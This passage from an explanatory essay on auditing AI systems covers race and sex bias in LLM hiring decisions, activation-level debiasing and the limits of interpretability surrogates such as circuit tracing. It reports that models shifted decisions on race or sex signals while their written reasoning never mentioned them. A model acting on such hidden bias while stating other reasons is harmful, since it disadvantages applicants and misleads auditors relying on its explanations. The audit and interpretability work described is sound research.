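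They then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page. When the company was Meta, Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking the models to reason in writing before deciding eliminated the gaps, but also telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back. In all these tests, the clear gaps favoured Black candidates and women.

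An auditor who used the simple prompt would have found almost no bias and falsely reassured the employer. A surrogate can capture this interaction between race and the prompt only if the prompt varies in the sample. The auditor should get the employer's exact instructions and also test changes the employer is likely to make.

Removing names didn't prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks took CVs without names and added a line about an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. In the realistic setting, the models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. The bias didn't show in the models' written reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the signal of race or sex changed, but there was no mention of race or sex in its reasoning.

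*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated procedure for finding features like these. It proposes features of the text that might matter, tests them on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, and reports those that affect decisions but don't appear in the model's stated reasons. At each stage it drops some features and tests the rest on more cases, and it requires stronger evidence because it tests many features at once. The auditor no longer has to think of every feature, but the procedure can't test one it never proposes.

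Karvonen and Marks also reduced the bias inside models whose weights they had. They compared the network's average internal activity on texts about Black and white people, and treated the difference as the direction in which the network represents race. They then moved every text's activity to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for sex. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test. They found the direction from explicit signals such as names, but the change also reduced the effect of the colleges. This is good evidence that the colleges mattered partly because of what they implied about race. A surrogate fitted to outputs could not have shown this.

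### Simplified models of a network's internals

Researchers who have access to a network's internals often build simplified models of them too. These models can fail in the same way as a surrogate for a lender's system, because researchers fit them to a sample of cases and usually check them on similar cases.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to close brackets in the right order. The training strings had 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The researchers simplified the models' attention, the mechanism that controls how much each earlier symbol influences the next prediction. One method kept only the dimensions along which attention's internal values varied most. With four dimensions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original on nearly all strings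 with familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original still closed brackets almost perfectly, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

The researchers chose the dimensions using 1,000 training strings. Their analysis suggests that the simplified model kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which was enough for familiar patterns. The method apparently discarded finer information because it varied less, although the original model needed it for new patterns. R squared has the same weakness in an audit, since a surrogate can score highly while missing information that varies little in the audit data but matters in new cases.

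Another method let only the most relevant earlier symbol influence each prediction. The resulting surrogate matched the original network even on new patterns, but not on deeper nesting. It was slightly more accurate than the original there, so an auditor relying on it would have overestimated the network's accuracy on those inputs.

Friedman and colleagues found the same problem in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go, though no less closely on more deeply nested Java. The match was worst on words that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one component that seems to copy such words reduced agreement on them to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. These models were still small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that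 simplifying a whole chain of components would cause larger failures.

### Replacement models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of simplification to Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and to a small 18-layer model. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a "replacement model" in which millions of more readable units, called features, reproduce the neurons' combined output. On average, at most a few hundred features are active at each point in a text.

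For the small model, the largest replacement had 10 million features and predicted the same most likely next piece of text as the original in 50% of test cases. The test excluded cases where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher. The normalised error in reproducing the neurons' output was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku. An auditor would reject a surrogate that matched only half of a lender's decisions, but this replacement has a harder task because it must reproduce what happens at every layer, and errors in early layers affect all later ones.

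To explain a single output, Ameisen and colleagues build a local surrogate for one prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes how this surrogate adds the reconstruction error back, so the neurons' original outputs stay intact. Any surrogate matches its system perfectly once its error is added back, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. The important measure is how much of the result passes through the error. In one example, the features accounted for 80% of the influence on the output by a lenient measure and 61% by a strict one.

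The unexplained part can be largest where an auditor most needs an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written in jumbled capitals, for malicious software. Haiku refused, but almost everything the method showed for the jumbled words was error, so they could not trace the refusal to its source. The method also holds attention fixed, so it misses any step that depends on attention. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the method showed that the model picked option B because B was marked internally as correct, but not how the model recognised the right year.

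Researchers with this kind of access can change a feature inside the replacement, make the same change inside the original, and see whether the effects agree, which is impossible with a black box. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The differences grew considerably over later layers. They also warn that even a replacement with no error on its training data might work differently from the original and fail on unfamiliar text.

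Later work found one way this happens. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the type of replacement used for Haiku on a small logical system whose true steps are known. The replacement could turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step calculations with the same results. The usual penalty for using many features encouraged this, much as a penalty on size can remove an interaction from a surrogate. In real language models, two types of replacement sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

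In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace calculations through the model's own neurons instead of training a replacement. The resulting descriptions were as sparse as those based on one common kind of learned feature. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons performed clearly worse than their learned features, but they used a different kind of feature and a cruder way of selecting neurons. Using the original neurons removes the reconstruction error, though a person still has to interpret what each neuron does.

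Unfamiliar cases are a greater problem for text than for a table. The lender's auditor can check whether a new applicant's income and debts fall within the range of the audit sample, but an auditor has no equally simple check for a CV. An auditor can follow Friedman and colleagues and hold back whole kinds of text instead of random cases. Keita and colleagues' CVs, for example, cover 24 occupational categories. An auditor could fit the surrogate to 23 of them, measure its fidelity on the one left out, and repeat this for each category. An auditor can test prompts the same way, by fitting the surrogate to decisions made under some of the employer's instructions and measuring its fidelity on decisions made under others.
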